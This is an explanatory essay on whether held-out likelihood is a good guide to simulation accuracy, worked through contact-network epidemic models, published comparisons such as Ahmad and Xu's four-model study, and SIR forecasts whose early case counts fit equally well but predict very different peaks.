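# Does held-out likelihood predict simulation accuracy? Evidence from epidemic contact networks and AI evaluation

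## Contact networks, epidemic simulation and likelihood

A contact network is a record of which people met closely enough to pass on an infection. Each person is a node, each contact between two people is an edge, and a person's degree is the number of different people they met. Epidemiologists can simulate an epidemic on such a network to estimate how many people an outbreak would reach or whether closing a classroom would slow it. Complete networks are rare, so they often run the simulation on a network generated by a statistical model. One way to choose the model is by likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the contacts researchers observed.

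A health officer with two models that give a week of a school's contact data nearly the same probability needs to know whether she can use either one to simulate a flu outbreak. *Effects of Contact Network Models on Stochastic Epidemic Simulations* (Ahmad and Xu, 2017) compared four network models and concluded that goodness of fit alone was not enough to decide this. However, Ahmad and Xu measured fit on the same data they had used to build the models, so they did not test whether likelihood on held-out data would be a better guide.

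### Gathering contact data

The most detailed records come from wearable sensors. Stehlé, Voirin and colleagues (2011), in *High-Resolution Measurements of Face-to-Face Contact Patterns in a Primary School*, gave radio badges to 232 children and 10 teachers in Lyon for two days in October 2009. The badges, worn on the chest, could exchange signals only when two wearers faced each other within about 1 to 1.5 metres. Any exchange within a 20-second window counted as contact. The system logged 77,602 contacts, 88% of them shorter than a minute. On an average day a child met 47 other children and spent about three times as long with classmates as with children from other classes.

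Phones can also record contacts over Bluetooth, though Qian, Cooke and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Contact Tracing Through Bluetooth and GPS Surveillance Data*, warn that these records include false contacts and miss real ones. Some researchers also use phones to simulate the spread of disease. In *Using smartphones to study vaccination decisions in the wild*, nearly 500 first-year students at a Danish university could catch a simulated infection when their phones came near each other. McCool, Mkandawire and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of local versus global risk and normative information*, plan a similar game for 2027, in which players also decide each day whether to quarantine.

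The older way to measure contacts is to ask people to list them. *Social contact patterns in the United Kingdom following the COVID-19 pandemic* (Goodfellow, Quilty and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 13,238 participants listed everyone they had spoken with in person or touched during one day. The average was 9.1 contacts overall and 13.8 for children. Diaries can cover a whole country and every setting, but they take a lot of effort to complete. In this survey, 70% of those who began dropped out before the diary stage the next day.

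Diaries also miss many contacts. Mastrandrea, Fournet and Barrat (2015), in *Contact Patterns in a High School*, used both badges and diaries to record contacts among the same students in Marseille. Of 379 students, 327 wore badges during the week and 120 returned a diary for one day. Among the 109 with usable data from both, the badges recorded 488 pairs in contact and the diaries 287, with only 202 pairs in common. The diaries omitted 68% of the pairs whose total contact was under five minutes according to the badges, but included every pair with more than an hour. Both methods gave nearly the same pattern of mixing between classes, so diaries may be good enough for modelling classes but poor for modelling individuals.

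### Why models stand in for the data

The most obvious reason to simulate populations is that most sensor datasets cover only a few hundred people in one building. *Integrating Human Mobility Models with Epidemic Modeling* describes complete data on contacts in homes, schools, workplaces and public spaces as nearly impossible to collect. Even the small datasets take a lot of time and labour, as Stack, Bansal and colleagues (2013) note in *Inferring population-level contact heterogeneity from common epidemic data*. For whole countries, modellers therefore build artificial populations. In *Synthetic populations for epidemic, demographic and mobility modeling*, Torre, Artigues and colleagues (2026) did this for Spain, France and Italy, using census data to place simulated people in households, schools and workplaces. Modellers can then use such a population to test a school closure or vaccination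 campaign before anyone introduces it.

Privacy is another reason to simulate on networks drawn from a model. A network of sexual partnerships or shared needles is dangerous to publish even without names, because someone who forms the only link between two groups may be recognisable from that position alone. Hod, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Modeling of Disease Transmission within Human Contact Networks*, add random noise to summary statistics of the network, fit a model to the noisy statistics and simulate on networks drawn from that model. In their experiments, the noise did little harm, and the largest bias came from choosing a network model that left out important structure.

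Sensor data omit people who never wore a badge. Génois, Vestergaard and colleagues (2015), in *Compensating for population sampling in simulations of epidemic spread*, took sensor data from a conference, a high school and an office, deleted people at random and simulated epidemics among those who remained. Large outbreaks became rarer, and vanished when enough people were missing, because a deleted person, like a vaccinated one, can't catch or pass on the infection. Putting the missing people back with random contacts made the outbreaks too large. Artificial contacts that copied the groups, durations and timing in the remaining data gave outbreaks closest to those simulated with the full data.

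### Running an outbreak on a network

The standard simulation is the SIR model, in which each person is susceptible, infectious or recovered. It is stochastic, meaning that chance decides each event. A simple version runs as follows:

1. Make one person infectious and everyone else susceptible.
2. For every edge between an infectious and a susceptible person, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it falls below the infection probability, the susceptible person catches the disease.
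3. For everyone who was infectious at the start of the step, draw another number. If it falls below the recovery probability, that person recovers and can't be infected again.
4. Repeat until nobody is infectious or the time runs out.

This example has five people, an infection probability of 0.3 and a recovery probability of 0.2. Ben has met Ana, Chloe and Dev. Chloe has also met Dev, and Dev has met Eli. Ana starts out infectious.

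In step one, Ana can infect only Ben. The draw is 0.12, below 0.3, so Ben becomes infected. Ana's recovery draw is 0.64, so she stays infectious. Three people are now susceptible, two are infectious and none have recovered.

In step two, Ana has nobody left to infect, but Ben can infect Chloe and Dev. Chloe draws 0.41 and escapes, while Dev draws 0.08 and is infected. In the recovery draws, Ana gets 0.15 and recovers, and Ben gets 0.77 and remains infectious. Two people are now susceptible (Chloe and Eli), two are infectious (Ben and Dev) and one has recovered (Ana). Chloe now has two infectious neighbours, so her chance of escaping infection in the next step is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

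The outbreak could have gone differently with other random draws. With probability 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, Ana recovers in the first step without infecting Ben, and the outbreak ends with her. Because one run reveals little about the typical outcome, researchers do many. Stack and colleagues ran 10,000 on each of their artificial networks. The outcome also depends on who starts the outbreak. Ana infects 0.3 people on average in the first step, whereas Ben, who has three contacts, would infect 0.9.

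### The likelihood of a network

A network model gives each pair of people a probability p of having met. Many models treat the pairs as independent. Once the probabilities are fixed, learning that Ana met Ben then does not change the chance that Ana met Chloe. The probability of the whole network is a product over pairs, and its logarithm is a sum:

log-likelihood = sum over all pairs of [ A log p + (1 − A) log(1 − p) ]

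Here A is 1 if the pair met and 0 if not. A pair contributes log p if it met and log(1 − p) if it did not. A result closer to zero means a better fit.

In a network of four people, Ben met Ana, Chloe and Dev, and no other pair met. A model that gives each of the six pairs a 0.5 probability of having met has a log-likelihood of 6 × log 0.5 = −4.16, using natural logarithms. Reversing the sign gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), 4.16, where lower is better. Dividing by six gives an NLL per pair of 0.693. This average lets researchers compare networks of different sizes.

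Three other models use only the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The star model has the right shape. The chain model attaches Dev to Chloe instead of Ben, and the triangle model joins Ana to Chloe and leaves Dev out.

| Pair | Met? | Star | Chain | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ben–Chloe | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ben–Dev | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chloe–Dev | no | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
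| Ana–Chloe | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ana–Dev | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Log-likelihood | | −1.34 | −4.11 | −4.11 |
| NLL per pair | | 0.223 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chance that Dev has no contacts | | 13% | 13% | 51% |

The star model scores much better than the chain and triangle models, which tie exactly. Both of the tied models produce three contacts on average, which is the true number. But an epidemic can't reach Dev in 51% of the networks drawn from the triangle model and 13% of those drawn from the chain, so an officer who wants to know Dev's risk can't treat the two as interchangeable.

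### In-sample and held-out scores

All these scores are in-sample, since each model is scored on the same network it was fitted to. Ahmad and Xu also report in-sample NLL per pair. A model with enough parameters can get a good in-sample score by fitting the chance features of one particular week. A held-out score avoids this problem because it is computed only on data kept back during fitting.

It isn't obvious what to hold out from a network, because removing people also removes their edges and damages the structure under study. Li, Levina and Zhu (2016), in *Network cross-validation by edge sampling*, therefore hold out random pairs of people. They estimate the missing entries from the rest of the network, fit each candidate model to the completed network, and score it on the held-out pairs. Chakrabarty, Sengupta and Chen (2025), in *Network Cross-Validation and Model Selection via Subsampling*,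 divide the network into subnetworks that share some people, fit the models to those, and test them on pairs of people who don't share a subnetwork.

In a network as small as the example, which model scores better depends on which pair is hidden. If Chloe–Dev is hidden and the probabilities stay the same, the chain model scores 1.61 and the triangle model 0.22. If Ana–Chloe is hidden instead, the ranking reverses. In real tests, researchers repeatedly hide many pairs to average out this effect.

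A researcher could also hold back a later day, for instance by fitting to the Thursday in Lyon and scoring on the Friday. This may be an easy test, because Mastrandrea and colleagues found that the pattern of contact between classes in Marseille was 93% to 98% similar from one day to another, although the individual contacts changed. Holding back whole classes is a harder test. In Marseille 92% of contacts took place within a class, so an unseen class is almost a new network, and a model with a separate number for each student has none for students outside its data. In all these designs the held-back data still come from ordinary school days, so a good score is no evidence about a week when half the classes are at home.

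### What counts as a faithful simulation

Simulation fidelity is how closely outcomes simulated from a model match outcomes on the real system or its full record. Researchers usually compare simulations on the model's networks with simulations on the recorded network, because they can't rerun a real epidemic thousands of times.

The result depends on which outcome the researcher compares. Two models could each simulate an outbreak that infects 60 children, but one outbreak might last two months with never more than 8 children ill at once, while the other has 35 ill in the second week. A school nurse would plan differently for each. Ahmad and Xu measure the area between the average susceptible, infectious and recovered curves rather than relying on final size, so their comparison also reflects differences in speed.

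Stack and colleagues give evidence that epidemics on two quite different networks can have similar early growth but different total numbers of infections. They simulated epidemics on networks with different spreads of degree, then tried to infer the type of network from a single outcome. The total number of infections was a good guide to network type, but early growth, measured as the average number of people each early case infects, was a poor one.

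An officer may care more about which policy to choose than about any of these numbers. Gemmetto, Barrat and Cattuto (2014), in *Mitigation of infectious disease at school*, used the Lyon data to compare closing selected classes with closing the whole school. A model could get every outbreak size wrong and still be useful for this choice if it ranked the two policies correctly. A model can also predict outbreak sizes well but rank the policies wrongly, because an intervention changes the network and a model that fits normal contacts may not fit those that remain. For a model fitted only to contacts between age groups, Hod and colleagues found errors of up to 0.04 in the share of people infected and up to 0.06 in the ratio of infections with treatment to infections without it.

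### Likelihood as a proxy

A proxy metric is a quantity people measure because the one they want is difficult or impossible to measure. Likelihood is a proxy when someone uses it to pick a model for simulation, and the contact data are a proxy too. Wang and Onnela (2024), in *Accounting for contact network uncertainty in epidemic inferences with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, point out that observed contacts only partly reveal the true ones, and true contacts only partly explain infection. Banholzer, Munday and colleagues (2025), in *The relative contribution of close-proximity contacts, shared classroom exposure and indoor air*, followed 67 Swiss students for six weeks and found 87 infections. Doubling the daily time in close proximity was associated with a 16% higher rate of transmission, while doubling the time in a shared classroom was associated with a rate about nine times as high.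 Even a perfect simulation of the contacts recorded by badges could therefore miss much of how a cold spreads through a school.

Held-out likelihood also differs from simulation accuracy in how the model runs. In one-step prediction, the model receives the true history and predicts only the next step, such as tomorrow's new cases given who is ill today. In free-running simulation, each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose a model predicts 10% too many new cases each day. Its forecast stays 10% too high if it receives the true count every day, but if it runs on its own output for ten days while most people are still susceptible, it ends with about 2.6 times the right number of new cases (1.1^10). Language models also run in both ways, since they learn to predict the next word of human text and then write by continuing from their own words.

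Even without feedback, an epidemic depends more heavily on people with many contacts than the likelihood does. The 242 people in the Lyon school form 29,161 pairs, and the likelihood has one term for each. Any one child appears in 241 of them, less than 1%, however many contacts the child has. Early in an outbreak, a child with 60 contacts is roughly three times as likely to catch the infection as a child with 20, and can then pass it to three times as many people, which makes the child about nine times as important to the early spread. People with many contacts are not very rare. *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission* reports that 13.7% of British survey participants had more than 20 contacts in a day before the pandemic.

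The order of contacts also matters. If Ana is infectious and meets Ben at nine, and Ben meets Chloe at ten, the infection can travel from Ana to Chloe that morning. If Ben meets Chloe before he meets Ana, it can't. Ahmad and Xu joined two people with an edge if they had met at any time, so both orders would give the same network, and every model would assign them the same likelihood.

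## Four contact-network models compared on six datasets

Ahmad and Xu tested four statistical models on six recorded contact networks to find out which one researchers should use to generate networks for epidemic simulations. Likelihood was a side question for them, but they reported it, so theirs is one of the few studies with both a likelihood score and an epidemic error for the same models.

### The four models

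All four models treat pairs of people as independent, so each is defined by a rule for the probability p that person i has met person j.

The Erdős-Rényi model gives every pair the same probability. For a network with N people and M edges, it is

p = M / [N(N − 1)/2]

Networks drawn from this model have the right number of edges on average, and the model preserves nothing else.

The degree model, a version of what network researchers call the Chung-Lu model, makes contact more likely between people who have many contacts:

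p = α × d_i × d_j

Here d_i is the degree of person i, and α is a constant that makes the expected number of edges equal M. In a large network, α is close to 1/(2M). Someone with 60 contacts in the data will have about 60 in a typical simulated network, but the model does not include classes or friendship groups.

The stochastic block model (block model for short) sorts people into communities. If i is in community a and j is in community b, then

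p = m_ab / n_ab

where m_ab is the number of edges between the two communities and n_ab is the number of pairs that could have met. This preserves the amount of contact within and between communities. Ahmad and Xu did not supply the communities. They used spectral clustering, an algorithm that finds groups from the pattern of contacts.

The degree-corrected block model combines both ideas:

p = θ_i × θ_j × ω_ab

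Here θ_i is person i's share of all the contacts in their community, and ω_ab is the number of edges between communities a and b. Within a community, each edge counts twice, once from each end. The model roughly preserves each person's degree and the mixing between communities.

Suppose a school has two year groups of 100 pupils, with 1,500 edges inside each year and 500 between them. The average pupil has 35 contacts. Fay, Gus, Hana and Ivo are in the younger year and Jon is in the older one. Fay, Gus and Jon have 60 contacts each, while Hana and Ivo have 20. The models give these probabilities of contact:

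| Pair | Erdős-Rényi | Degree | Block | Degree-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay–Gus (same year, 60 contacts each) | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Hana–Ivo (same year, 20 contacts each) | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Fay–Jon (different years, 60 contacts each) | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The block model treats Fay and Hana identically. It gives each of them about 35 contacts, give or take 5, so a pupil with 60 contacts would almost never appear in a simulated network. The degree model does produce such pupils, but it spreads their contacts over both years without regard to which year they are in.

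The product formulas can give probabilities above 1. In the largest of the six networks, a conference, the busiest person had 1,072 contacts. The degree formula gives that person a probability of about 1.08 of having met someone with 800 contacts. Ahmad and Xu don't explain how they handled such pairs.

### Six networks and one disease

The six networks come from quite different places.

| Network | Source | People | Pairs in contact | Average degree | Highest degree |
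|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYCCUPS | Phones logging Wi-Fi access points at a Bucharest university | 43 | 32.6% | 14.0 | 28 |
| Friends & Family | Bluetooth phones in a residential community | 123 | 22.8% | 27.8 | 73 |
| High School | Badges worn by three classes in Marseille | 126 | 21.7% | 27.1 | 55 |
| Infectious | Badges worn by one day's visitors to a Dublin science gallery | 201 | 3.3% | 6.56 | 21 |
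| Primary School | Badges worn by pupils and teachers in Lyon | 242 | 28.5% | 68.7 | 134 |
| HOPE | Badges recording who was in which room at a hackers' conference | 1,178 | 56.9% | 671 | 1,072 |

HOPE is so dense because everyone who attended the same talk counts as having met everyone else there.

For each network, Ahmad and Xu simulated 5,000 epidemics on the recorded contacts. They then fitted each model, drew 100 networks from it and ran 50 epidemics on each, for 5,000 epidemics per model. Every epidemic began with one randomly chosen infectious person and ran for 30 time steps. In each step, an infectious person infected each susceptible contact with probability 0.025 and recovered with probability 0.025.

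To compare the two sets of epidemics, the researchers averaged the 5,000 runs in each set to get curves for the susceptible, infectious and recovered populations over time. They then measured the area between the model's curve and the real network's curve for each group, and added the three areas. Suppose that at one step 60% of people are susceptible, 30% infectious and 10% recovered on the real network, while the model gives 50%, 38% and 12%. The gaps are 10, 8 and 2 percentage points, so this step adds 0.20 to the total area.

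### What they found

These are the averages over the six networks. Lower is better for both NLL and area.

| Model | Parameters | NLL per pair | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős-Rényi | 1 | 0.597 | 1.82 |
| Degree | 319 | 0.496 | 0.73 |
| Block | 328 | 0.504 | 1.43 |
| Degree-corrected block | 647 | 0.385 | 0.71 |

The degree and block models differ in likelihood by only 0.008 per pair, but the block model's epidemic error is twice as large. The degree and degree-corrected models differ in likelihood by 0.111, about fourteen times as much, but their areas differ by only 0.02. In both comparisons, the likelihood gap is a very poor guide to how much better one model's simulations are.

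However, the models rank in the same order in both columns, with the degree-corrected model first, followed by the degree model, the block model and Erdős-Rényi. A health officer who knew only the average likelihoods would have chosen the model whose simulations were most accurate on average.

Choosing by likelihood would have worked less well on individual networks. The degree-corrected model had the smallest area on Friends & Family, High School and Primary School, the degree model on HYCCUPS and HOPE, and the block model on Infectious. Since the degree-corrected model had the best likelihood, choosing by likelihood would have missed the best simulator on three of the six networks. The likelihood ranking of the degree and block models also varied between datasets.

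Ahmad and Xu conclude that preserving degrees matters more than preserving communities. The averages support this, and it fits the disproportionate role that people with many contacts play early in an outbreak. The exception is Infectious, where the block model did best even though the busiest visitor had more than three times the average number of contacts, the largest ratio in the six networks. The block model probably did better there because people who visited the gallery at different hours could not meet, so communities mattered more than in a school.

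The block model may also have had too few communities to do well elsewhere. On average it used only about nine more parameters than the degree model, which are the contact probabilities within and between communities. Three communities require six such probabilities and four require ten, so most of the networks probably had only a handful of communities. Using more communities might have narrowed the gap.

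None of the errors is very large. The size of the numbers suggests that the curves show shares of the population. If so, an area of 1.43 over 30 steps means that the average model curves put about 2.4% of people in the wrong group at any given time, compared with about 1.2% for the degree model. Whether that difference matters depends on what the simulation is for.

### Does goodness of fit fail as a guide?

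The near-tie between the degree and block models is Ahmad and Xu's main evidence that goodness of fit is not enough, but there are several reasons to be careful with this evidence.

The average gap of 0.008 per pair adds up over a whole network. The 201 visitors in the Infectious network form 20,100 pairs, so a gap of that size would total about 160 log units, meaning that one model gives the data a probability e^160 times as high as the other. A statistician wouldn't consider two models with similar numbers of parameters tied if they differed by that much. This calculation is only an illustration, because 0.008 is an average over six datasets and the gap on Infectious itself may be larger, smaller or reversed.

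The printed likelihoods may not be accurate enough to compare the degree and block models. The Erdős-Rényi score depends only on p, the share of pairs in contact, and can be recomputed as −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The shares in the table of networks give an average score of about 0.52, but the printed average is 0.597. The paper does not explain this difference, which is about ten times the gap between the degree and block models.

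A bigger problem is that the likelihood is in-sample, which favours the degree-corrected model because it has about twice as many parameters as the degree model. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a standard correction for this. It estimates how well a model would score on new data by charging one log unit for each fitted parameter. (The published figure is usually doubled, and lower is better.)

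In a 201-person network, the degree model has 201 parameters, so its AIC penalty is 201 log units, more than the 160 in the illustration. The right penalty for the block model is less clear, because most of its parameters are community labels and the AIC is meant for quantities that vary smoothly. The degree model keeps its lead if each label carries the same penalty as a degree, but the block model moves ahead by about 30 log units if the labels carry none. Held-out likelihood could therefore plausibly rank either model higher.

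The correction probably wouldn't remove the degree-corrected model's lead over the degree model. In a network of 319 people, the average size here, the correction for 328 extra parameters is about 0.006 per pair, far less than the lead of 0.111. For HYCCUPS, which has only 43 people, a similar calculation gives roughly 0.05 per pair, which is more serious.

The simulation errors are in-sample too. Ahmad and Xu fitted each model to a network, then compared the model's epidemics with epidemics on that same network. An officer would want to simulate next week's outbreak, on contacts nobody has recorded yet. Ahmad and Xu acknowledge that in practice researchers would have to estimate the parameters from partial data, and that the more complex models might overfit.

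All the simulations used the same infection probability, which produces very different outbreaks on different networks. In the first step, a person with the average number of contacts infects about 17 others at HOPE, 1.7 at the Lyon school and 0.16 in the Dublin gallery. At HOPE, nearly everyone would catch the infection within three or four steps. After that, the curves depend only on how fast people recover, which doesn't depend on the network. This is probably why all the models did best on HOPE, as Ahmad and Xu suggest. With a less contagious disease, many outbreaks would die out early, and the models might rank differently.

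Averaging the curves also hides some errors. If half the outbreaks on one network infect nobody and the other half infect everyone, the average curve can look the same as on a network where every outbreak infects half the people. A school planning for a large outbreak needs to distinguish these two cases.

The contacts also had no duration or date. A 20-second exchange and a whole afternoon together each counted as one edge, and infection could spread along any edge at every step. Finally, the comparison covered only four models, all of which treat pairs as independent, so it is hard to generalize about how closely likelihood and simulation error are related.

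### A similar comparison in an office

In an older study, *Modelling workplace contact networks*, Potter, Smieszek and Sailer (2013) ran nearly the same test with better controls for some of these problems. They used contact diaries from 50 members of three research groups at a Swiss university. Their models predict how long each pair of colleagues spent in contact on a given day, so duration is part of the network. They tried fifteen infection rates, from 0.009 to 0.135 per minute of contact. For each model, they drew 500 networks and simulated 10,000 epidemics on each.

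They fitted five versions of the model, each with different information about the staff, and reported each one's AIC. To test whether each version identified the right spreaders, they ranked the staff by how many colleagues each person would be expected to infect, and compared this ranking with the one from the real contacts. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

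| Information in the model | AIC (lower is better) | Tau, lowest infection rate | Tau, highest infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking route between desks, same floor | 894 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Research group, shared projects | 805 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Research group only | 803 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| All of the above, plus sex and job role | 771 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus how sociable each group is | 773 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

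The AIC predicted accuracy on outbreak size well. The two models with the best AIC gave average outbreak sizes closest to those on the real contacts, and the model with the worst AIC was the least accurate. All five models were fairly close to one another, and all were more accurate than assuming that everyone mixes at random.

AIC was a poorer guide to which model would best identify the likely spreaders. The model based on desks and floors had by far the worst AIC, yet it ranked individuals better than either of the models based on groups and projects at all four infection rates for which Potter and colleagues report the rankings. The university could therefore have used AIC to choose a model for predicting how many staff would fall ill, but using it to choose among the three simpler models would have been a mistake if the aim was to give a limited supply of vaccine to the likeliest spreaders.

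The study also suggests how much Ahmad and Xu may have lost by ignoring duration. Potter and colleagues randomly shuffled the contacts of a simulated network among the staff, keeping only their number and lengths. Epidemics on the shuffled networks were much closer to those on the real contacts than were epidemics in which people mixed at random and all contacts had the same length. Much of the error from random mixing in this office therefore comes from treating all contacts as equally long, which an unweighted network also does.

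The AIC is meant to estimate performance on new data, but it is calculated from the data used to fit the model. Potter and colleagues did not hold out any contacts.

### Held-out scores in practice

Network researchers often score held-out tests with a measure other than likelihood. *Goodness of Fit in Social Networks* (Dabbs, 2014) describes a common test that hides a random share of the edges. A popular score is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen missing edge a higher probability than a randomly chosen pair with no edge. The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving them all would leave it unchanged, but the simulated networks would have half as many contacts and much smaller outbreaks.

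Dabbs tested the method on artificial networks whose true structure he knew. When the true network had three communities, a block model with two underfitted and one with four overfitted. He found the block model more sensitive to such mistakes than two more flexible models. This is a reason to doubt the in-sample scores of the block models in Ahmad and Xu's study, where an algorithm estimated the number of communities.

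*Consistencies and inconsistencies between model selection and link prediction in networks* (Vallès-Català, Peixoto and colleagues, 2017) tested how often an in-sample score with a penalty for complexity and a held-out test would choose different models. It used 25 real networks, including friendships, airports and film ratings, and compared ordinary and degree-corrected block models, each in two versions with different assumptions about the communities. The in-sample score was description length, the number of bits needed to record both the communities and the network. A more complicated model scores better only if it shortens the description of the network by more than the extra bits it requires. The held-out score was the AUC after removing 5% of the edges, repeated 30 to 150 times per network.

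Description length and missing-edge prediction favoured the same model in 81% of comparisons. For the airports, a degree-corrected model did best on both. For the film ratings, a degree-corrected model gave the shortest description, but a version without degree correction predicted missing edges better.

When the in-sample score and the held-out test disagree, the held-out test can be the one that is wrong. Vallès-Català and colleagues give an example in which it rejects the true model. Suppose a block model generated a network with many communities and exactly 100 edges between any two of them. Removing one edge leaves that pair of communities with 99, so the fitted block model gives the missing edge a slightly lower probability than almost every unconnected pair between other communities. Its AUC can then fall below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A degree-corrected model avoids the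 problem by absorbing the missing edge into its estimates for the two people, so it gets a better AUC even though it is needlessly complicated. The problem arises because AUC depends only on how the model ranks edges by probability. Held-out likelihood would barely be affected by the difference between 99 and 100 edges.

Held-out likelihood is routinely used to evaluate models of timestamped events, such as calls and emails, and Xu's group has used it since *CHIP* (2019). These models use Hawkes processes, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Researchers usually fit the model to the earlier events and compute the average log-likelihood of the later ones. For instance, *Parsimonious Hawkes Processes for temporal networks modelling* (2025) holds out the last 20%.

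The test data are not always fully held out. *A Mutually Exciting Latent Space Hawkes Process Model for Continuous-time Networks* (2022) selects the size of each model by its likelihood on the test data, then reports the likelihood on those same data. This makes the scores somewhat too high, though perhaps not by much, because size was the only number chosen this way.

One paper from Xu's group, *The Multivariate Community Hawkes Model for Dependent Relational Events in Continuous-time Networks* (Soliman, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), checks simulations as well as held-out likelihood. It fits three models to several datasets, including 2,161 phone calls among 70 people and 5,117 hostile acts between countries. The models are the paper's own (MULCH), CHIP and an older block Hawkes model (BHM). To check the simulations, it counts small patterns of three events, such as Ana calling Ben, Ben calling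 back and Ana calling Chloe, all within a week, and measures how much the counts in simulated data differ from the real counts.

| Model | Phone calls: held-out log-likelihood per event | Phone calls: error in pattern counts | Disputes: held-out log-likelihood per event | Disputes: error in pattern counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULCH | −3.82 | 16.5% | −3.53 | 92.3% |
| CHIP | −4.83 | 79.3% | −3.67 | 91.0% |
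| BHM | −5.37 | 51.1% | −5.33 | 97.6% |

On the phone calls, MULCH has the best held-out likelihood and is also the best simulator. CHIP predicts future calls better than BHM but simulates the call patterns worse. In CHIP, a call from Ana to Ben makes another call from Ana to Ben more likely but doesn't affect whether Ben calls back, so its simulations contain few two-way exchanges. This harms its likelihood less than its simulations, because people often call the same person repeatedly and every repeated call contributes to the likelihood. On the disputes, all three models simulate badly, including the two with good likelihoods.

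This is the closest evidence on held-out likelihood and simulated networks, but Soliman and colleagues chose the number of communities separately for each score, so the version of CHIP with the good likelihood may not be the version that simulated the patterns. An error in three-event patterns is also not the same as an error in outbreak size.

Even two held-out scores can rank the same models differently. In *Spectral clustering for dependent community Hawkes process models of temporal networks*, Zhao, Soliman and colleagues (2025) compared held-out likelihood with AUC for predicting which pairs would be in contact during a short period. On emails from the energy company Enron, the model with the worst likelihood of five had the best AUC. On emails from a European research institute, BHM had the best likelihood of four models and the worst AUC. Part of the reason, as Soliman and colleagues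 point out, is that likelihood counts every message between two people, while this AUC counts each pair only once per period. Repeated contact may matter a great deal for an infection that needs hours of exposure, but for one that passes in a minute, it matters more which pairs meet at all. A researcher would have to decide which of these the disease resembles before using a held-out score to choose a model for epidemics.

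No published study appears to have scored contact-network models by held-out likelihood and then compared their simulated epidemics with epidemics on real contacts. Some studies come close. Ahmad and Xu, in *Continuous-Time Simulation of Epidemic Processes on Dynamic Interaction Networks*, study epidemics on networks whose links appear and disappear. Le, Hambridge and Onnela (2024), in *Temporal Configuration Model*, extend degree-preserving models to changing networks and compare three of them on records of student proximity. They also derive formulas for the early spread of an SIR epidemic.

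The missing test could be run on existing data from Lyon, which cover a Thursday and a Friday. A researcher could fit all four of Ahmad and Xu's models to Thursday's data, score them on Friday's, and then compare epidemics simulated on the models' networks with epidemics simulated on the real Friday network. Repeating the comparison at several infection rates, from one where most outbreaks die out to one where nearly every child falls ill, would show whether the degree model keeps its advantage over the block model on a day that neither model was fitted to.

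## Epidemic curves that fit equally well and forecast different peaks

In the first weeks of an outbreak, health officials rarely have a contact network to fit. They have daily case counts, so they fit an epidemic model to those and run it forward to forecast how high cases will climb. They judge the model by how well it matches the case counts instead of by the likelihood of a network. Early in an epidemic, a good match often doesn't mean the simulation will be accurate, even when the model's equations are exactly right.

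### Why early cases reveal only the growth rate

For large populations, modellers usually replace the random draws of the SIR model with equations for the average numbers of susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R) people:

dS/dt = −β × S × I / N

dI/dt = β × S × I / N − I / D

dR/dt = I / D

N is the population and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The equations assume homogeneous mixing, meaning every pair of people is equally likely to meet.

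At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

dI/dt = (β − 1/D) × I

Infections then grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day. β and D are both unknown, but the early curve depends only on this rate, so any pair of values that gives the same rate fits equally well.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic to show how badly this can affect a forecast. They generated the epidemic from the SIR equations, then estimated β and D from the early infections using gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. Although the model was correct by construction, two pairs of parameters that fitted the early infections identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the algorithm returned depended on the starting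 value of D, an arbitrary choice that an officer might never think to check.

They call this underspecification, meaning that many different models score equally well on held-out data, so the score can't be used to choose among them. In the same paper, they also find it in image classifiers retrained from different random seeds.

Two hypothetical diseases show how the peaks can differ so much. One spreads slowly and lasts a long time, while the other spreads quickly and is soon over. Both start with 10 infectious people in a city of a million.

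| | Slow disease | Fast disease |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate (β) | 0.15 a day | 0.6 a day |
| Infectious period (D) | 20 days | 2 days |
| Early growth rate (β − 1/D) | 0.10 a day | 0.10 a day |
| Infectious on day 30 | about 200 people | about 200 people |
| Reproduction number (β × D) | 3 | 1.2 |
| Infectious at the peak | 30% | 1.5% |
| Ever infected | 94% | 31% |

The reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. It determines the peak. Dividing the second SIR equation by the first and solving gives the infectious share in terms of the susceptible share:

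I/N = 1 − S/N + ln(S/N) / R₀

Infections peak when each case infects exactly one other person, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/R₀. The share infectious at the peak is therefore

1 − (1 + ln R₀) / R₀

This gives 300,000 people infectious at once with the slow disease and 15,000 with the fast one. On day 50 the two curves are still within about 5% of each other, and ordinary reporting errors could easily hide a gap that small.

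Officers usually see new cases rather than the number of people currently infectious. Early counts of new cases don't distinguish the two diseases, because nobody knows how many people were infectious at the start. The same 200 infectious people would cause about 120 new cases a day with the fast disease and only 30 with the slow one. But if the slow disease began with 40 infectious people instead of 10, both diseases would cause 6 new cases on the first day and nearly the same number each day for weeks afterwards.

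The fits so far are in-sample, but a held-out score wouldn't necessarily distinguish the models any better. If the officer held out every fifth day of the first month, or the last five days, both models would predict the held-out counts equally well. To tell them apart, she would need to hold out days from later in the epidemic, when enough people have been infected to slow its spread, but early on those days haven't happened yet.

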